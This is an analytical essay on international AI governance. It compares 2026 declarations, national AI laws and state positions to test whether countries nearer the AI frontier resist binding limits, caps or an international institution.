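On 15 November the US State Department released the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology, which the UAE, India, Japan and South Korea had signed. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that the signatories had China in mind. The declaration aims to keep technology away from rivals and does not limit frontier AI.

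| State | Call for Control, launch list of 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | not listed | signed | not confirmed |
| India | not listed | not listed | signed |
| UAE | signed | not listed | signed |
| Saudi Arabia | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| South Korea | not listed | not listed | signed |
| Japan | not listed | took part but did not sign | signed |

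India, Japan and South Korea did not join either safety text but signed the American one, so a general dislike of joint declarations cannot explain their absence. They may avoid AI initiatives that the United States has not joined. But the texts also cover very different subjects, and a government can protect its chip technology without changing how it supervises AI developers.

A government that did not sign may still support safety rules. It may have received no invitation, had too little time, been revising its own law or preferred another forum. In September, South Korea's science minister and Indian officials had rejected slowing their own countries' AI work, but neither text included a slowdown. By the time of the Paris meeting, India was considering compulsory vetting before release, which is stricter than anything in the Paris Call.

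## Are states closer to the frontier more opposed to limits?

A government's laws are better evidence of the limits it will accept than the declarations it signs, because laws bind the country's own companies. The August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues is the widest comparison of such laws outside the United States and China, and it allows a first test of whether states nearer the frontier regulate less.

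### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The sample consists of nineteen states and the EU. A state qualified only if no developer headquartered there had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP or more by 30 July 2026. The researchers wanted every region represented and took account of which languages the team could read, so the sample is not random. France, India, Japan, South Korea and the UAE are in the sample, but Saudi Arabia, Finland and Norway are not.

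The team searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for four kinds of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, rules on evaluating models, prohibitions (with any arrangements for detecting breaches), and duties to report serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who has to act, whether the text is binding and what happens to anyone who ignores it. They found 382 provisions and recorded 205 confirmed absences, where a complete search found nothing.

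Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding law in force. The EU has 26 of the 85, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Even a binding provision may not apply to the companies that build models. Britain's 12 all come from two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none places a duty on a developer of general-purpose AI.

Only the EU and South Korea use training compute to decide which models are subject to duties. South Korea has 16 provisions, half of them binding. Japan has 25, and none is binding. The UAE has 32, of which only two are binding, both data-protection rules in a Dubai financial zone. India has 20, of which one is binding. France and Germany have 15 between them, and neither has added a binding rule of its own to EU law.

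General strength in AI does not explain this spread. Schwab and colleagues scored each jurisdiction on its economy, defence, computing resources, diplomacy and institutions. France and Britain scored highest, followed by Japan in third place and South Korea in fourth. Yet South Korea is the only state in the sample that wrote its own binding chain of duties for model developers, while Japan has no binding law in any of the four areas.

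Guidance can constrain companies even when it is not law, though, so Japan's zero makes its companies look freer than they are. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Similarly, the UAE central bank's guidance on AI is not formally law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence.

The study's best evidence for the claim is that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have each drafted a law, not yet passed, that would impose binding duties on developers, while countries with larger AI industries mostly prefer voluntary rules. Three of the four score in the lower half of the sample. Schwab and colleagues ask whether countries become less ambitious about regulation as their AI industries grow, but leave the question open.

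The four bills are weak evidence because none has passed, and a parliament with no AI industry to protect loses little by drafting a strict bill. Two Chilean experts expected Chile's bill not to advance in its present form. The EU and South Korea, which have passed laws with compute thresholds, both have companies that train large models.

The paper is a draft. It says in one place that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but in another it counts a South Korean article that does. Language models helped extract about four-fifths of the records. Researchers then checked these, but nobody on the team read Korean or Arabic well, and the South Korean and Emirati results depend on those checks.

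### Eight states for comparison

The study leaves out the two leaders. The US government rejects global governance of AI and compulsory licensing at home, yet it used export law to take Anthropic's best model off the market. The administration evidently objects more to limits that others would impose than to those it can impose itself.

China's interim measures on generative AI, binding since 2023, require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion. The measures mainly concern content, not catastrophic risk. Chatham House quotes their stated aim of "placing equal emphasis on development and security". China has its own international AI organisation but did not join the Seoul agreement on severe-risk thresholds.

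Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies choose to provide, but it cannot order changes to them. At Macron's meeting in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise and promised to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

According to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone". But Britain and Japan, which both took part, were not among the six states that signed.

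Canada and Singapore support stronger international rules than they have at home. Both endorsed the September call for mandatory testing, and Canada also signed the Paris Call. But Canada relies on a voluntary code that the major frontier developers have not signed. An expert interviewed for the study expected no general AI law there, because the government's priority is to turn research into business. Singapore publishes testing tools that companies can choose to use, and has committed to testing frontier models itself.

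Germany and France resisted binding duties for foundation models in 2023, but Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was among the first to endorse the September call. Finland and Norway, which led that call, have little frontier industry to protect. Finland has to apply the EU's AI Act, while Norway is outside the EU.

### Distance and position, side by side

The table lists states from the leaders to those with the least frontier industry. The United States, China and South Korea rank first, second and third by model scores. France and Canada come next because each has a company, Mistral and Cohere respectively, that trains large general-purpose models below 10²⁶ FLOP. The next seven follow the order of the 2024 Global AI Index, which measures overall capacity, and Finland and Norway come last.

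The order below South Korea is rough. Britain is especially hard to place because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

A law on developers already in force counts as support for binding duties. Support for an international institution may mean only a wish to explore one. "None found" means that these laws, declarations and press reports record no position, though the government may have taken one elsewhere.

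| State | Testing | Binding domestic duties on developers | International institution | Cap or pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | supports, if voluntary | opposes | opposes | opposes, by implication |
| China | supports (2023) | supports | supports, on its own terms | none found |
| South Korea | supports | supports | none found | opposes slowing at home |
| France | supports | supports, through the EU | supports | none found |
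| Canada | supports | none found | supports | none found |
| Singapore | supports | none found | supports | none found |
| United Kingdom | supports | none found | none found | none found |
| Germany | supports | supports, through the EU | supports | none found |
| India | supports | none found; consulting on a law | none found | opposes pausing at home |
| Japan | supports | opposed in 2025; now reviewing its law | none found | none found |
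| Saudi Arabia | supports (2024) | none found | none found | none found |
| UAE | supports | none found | supports | none found |
| Finland | supports | supports, through the EU | supports | none found |
| Norway | supports | none found | supports | none found |

The first column cannot test the claim, because every government supports some kind of testing. If states near the frontier resisted limits more, support for the institution and for binding duties should be clearly higher in the further half of the table. Four of the seven nearest states support the institution (China, France, Canada and Singapore), as do four of the seven furthest (Germany, the UAE, Finland and Norway). Three states in the nearer half support binding duties, compared with two in the further half.

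### Does opposition peak just behind the leaders?

If states closer to the frontier are more opposed to limits, South Korea should be the most opposed of the six. It has the best models outside the two leading countries and is paying for a frontier project. Its science minister did reject slowing down, but South Korea also has the strictest law on developers that any of the six states wrote for itself. A government can firmly oppose a freeze and still accept binding safety duties, as long as those duties let its companies keep growing.

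China is even closer to the leader and, judging by the table, is less opposed to limits than the United States. Its refusal of the Seoul agreement is evidence against this, but its view of a cap would matter far more than either piece of evidence.

The result is similar in a larger group of countries. Chatham House lists eighteen with their ranks on the 2024 index, from the United States (first) to Vietnam (58th). Three of the nine highest-ranked (Singapore, Germany and Canada) endorsed the September call at its launch, compared with two of the nine lowest-ranked (Spain and the UAE).

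The absences are weak evidence that strong AI countries were more likely to stay away. Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing, but so were Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam, which have far less to protect. We can also infer little from France's absence, since Macron soon asked for an international organisation himself.

These endorsements can test only the broad claim that states near the frontier oppose limits of every kind. Nobody proposed a freeze to these governments, so the narrower claim that such states oppose a freeze remains untested. Of the six states, only South Korea and India had officials who publicly refused to slow their own work, and they gave nearly opposite reasons. South Korean officials said their country had too much ground to make up, while Indian officials said theirs was not at the frontier.

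The EU provides some support for the claim. When France, Germany and Italy resisted compulsory duties for foundation models in 2023, France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, then one of Europe's few other developers of large models. Governments with a promising domestic company were quicker to object than most of their neighbours. But they were protecting companies from regulation in general, since neither company was close to the leaders and the duties would not have kept anyone at their current rank.

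### Is the United States the main opponent?

The United States is the only state in the table that opposes both binding domestic duties and an international institution. Most of the developers that either would restrain are American, which gives it a plain reason to oppose them. Under a freeze, a leading state would keep its rank but give up the revenue and military advantage it expects from better models.

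The United States' lead in AI cannot explain why its position changed, because it already led when Joe Biden's government signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Under Donald Trump, it refused to sign the much weaker Paris declaration in February 2025 and declined to give a clear reason, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. Britain also refused, but it signed separate commitments on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. The two governments disagree widely on testing and international standards, so it would be a mistake to count both refusals as resistance to limits.

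### Washington, Brussels and data centres

Many close allies of the United States endorsed the September call, so ties to the United States did not determine which states endorsed it. Canada, Germany, Finland and Norway all belong to NATO, Australia is a treaty ally, and Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. The UAE also endorsed the call, although it needs American permission to buy chips.

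Japan and South Korea, which both rely on American military protection, did not sign, but Australia relies on it too and did. It is also unclear whether signing displeased the US government, since its treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting in November. Only a cap that the US government opposed would really test the Vassal's Wager.

EU membership explains domestic law better than distance from the frontier does. France and Germany argued against duties on model developers but became bound by them anyway. Outside the EU, their laws might have looked more like Canada's or Japan's. Membership explains diplomacy less well, because most EU members did not endorse the September call at its launch.

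Income from data centres does not predict a state's position either. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have similar plans to host foreign AI companies, but only the UAE endorsed the call. France also seeks data centres, and it wants independent testers to examine models before release. But testing costs a host very little, and the hosts might side with South Korea on a low cap.

National habits of lawmaking fit these states' approaches to AI at least as well as any of these explanations. South Korea writes duties into statutes, Japan and Singapore publish guidance, and Britain builds institutions to test AI models. However, this explanation is partly circular, because the same laws are both the evidence for the habit and what the habit is supposed to explain. It also gives no indication of how any of these governments would vote on a treaty.

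### How much weight the comparison can bear

Fourteen states are too few to separate overlapping causes. France is near the frontier, belongs to the EU, hosts data centres and has a president with strong views on AI, and any of these could explain its position on limits. Even if the nearest of the six states to the frontier were also the firmest opponent of limits, that would be weak evidence, because it would happen one time in six if opposition had nothing to do with distance.

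The coding also involves judgment. France counts as a supporter of an institution because of what Macron said after the launch in September, and China because it set up an organisation of its own. If only the launch list counted, the nearer half of the table would have two supporters (Canada and Singapore) and the further half four, which would give the claim some support.

Many of the positions require no action from the states that take them. The President of the Republic of Finland lists Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the UAE among those calling for mandatory testing, but none of the five has a binding law in force that requires developers to test general-purpose models. South Africa's president also signed, although Schwab and colleagues found no South African provision in any of their four areas and the government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April.

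Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, raised a related objection in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing their existing laws and making developers liable. He suggested prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. France's and Germany's commitment is therefore better judged by whether they back the European Commission when it first tries to restrict a powerful model, particularly if the model is Mistral's, than by a signature.

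Positions also change with leaders, as the American case shows. Germany opposed compulsory duties under Olaf Scholz and called for mandatory testing under Merz. In Chile, the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported its predecessor's AI bill. France's position could change after the presidential election of April 2027 without any change in its distance from the frontier.

The last column is nearly empty because almost no government has had to answer the question. The domestic laws do not fill the gap, since none of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found in their sample defines a level of capability at which it takes effect. The Emirati ethics principles come closer than most because they rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, but they are not binding.

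The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further and commits developers not to proceed when the risk of losing control is unacceptable. Its signatories are companies, so it does not show how any of the fourteen governments would respond to a cap.
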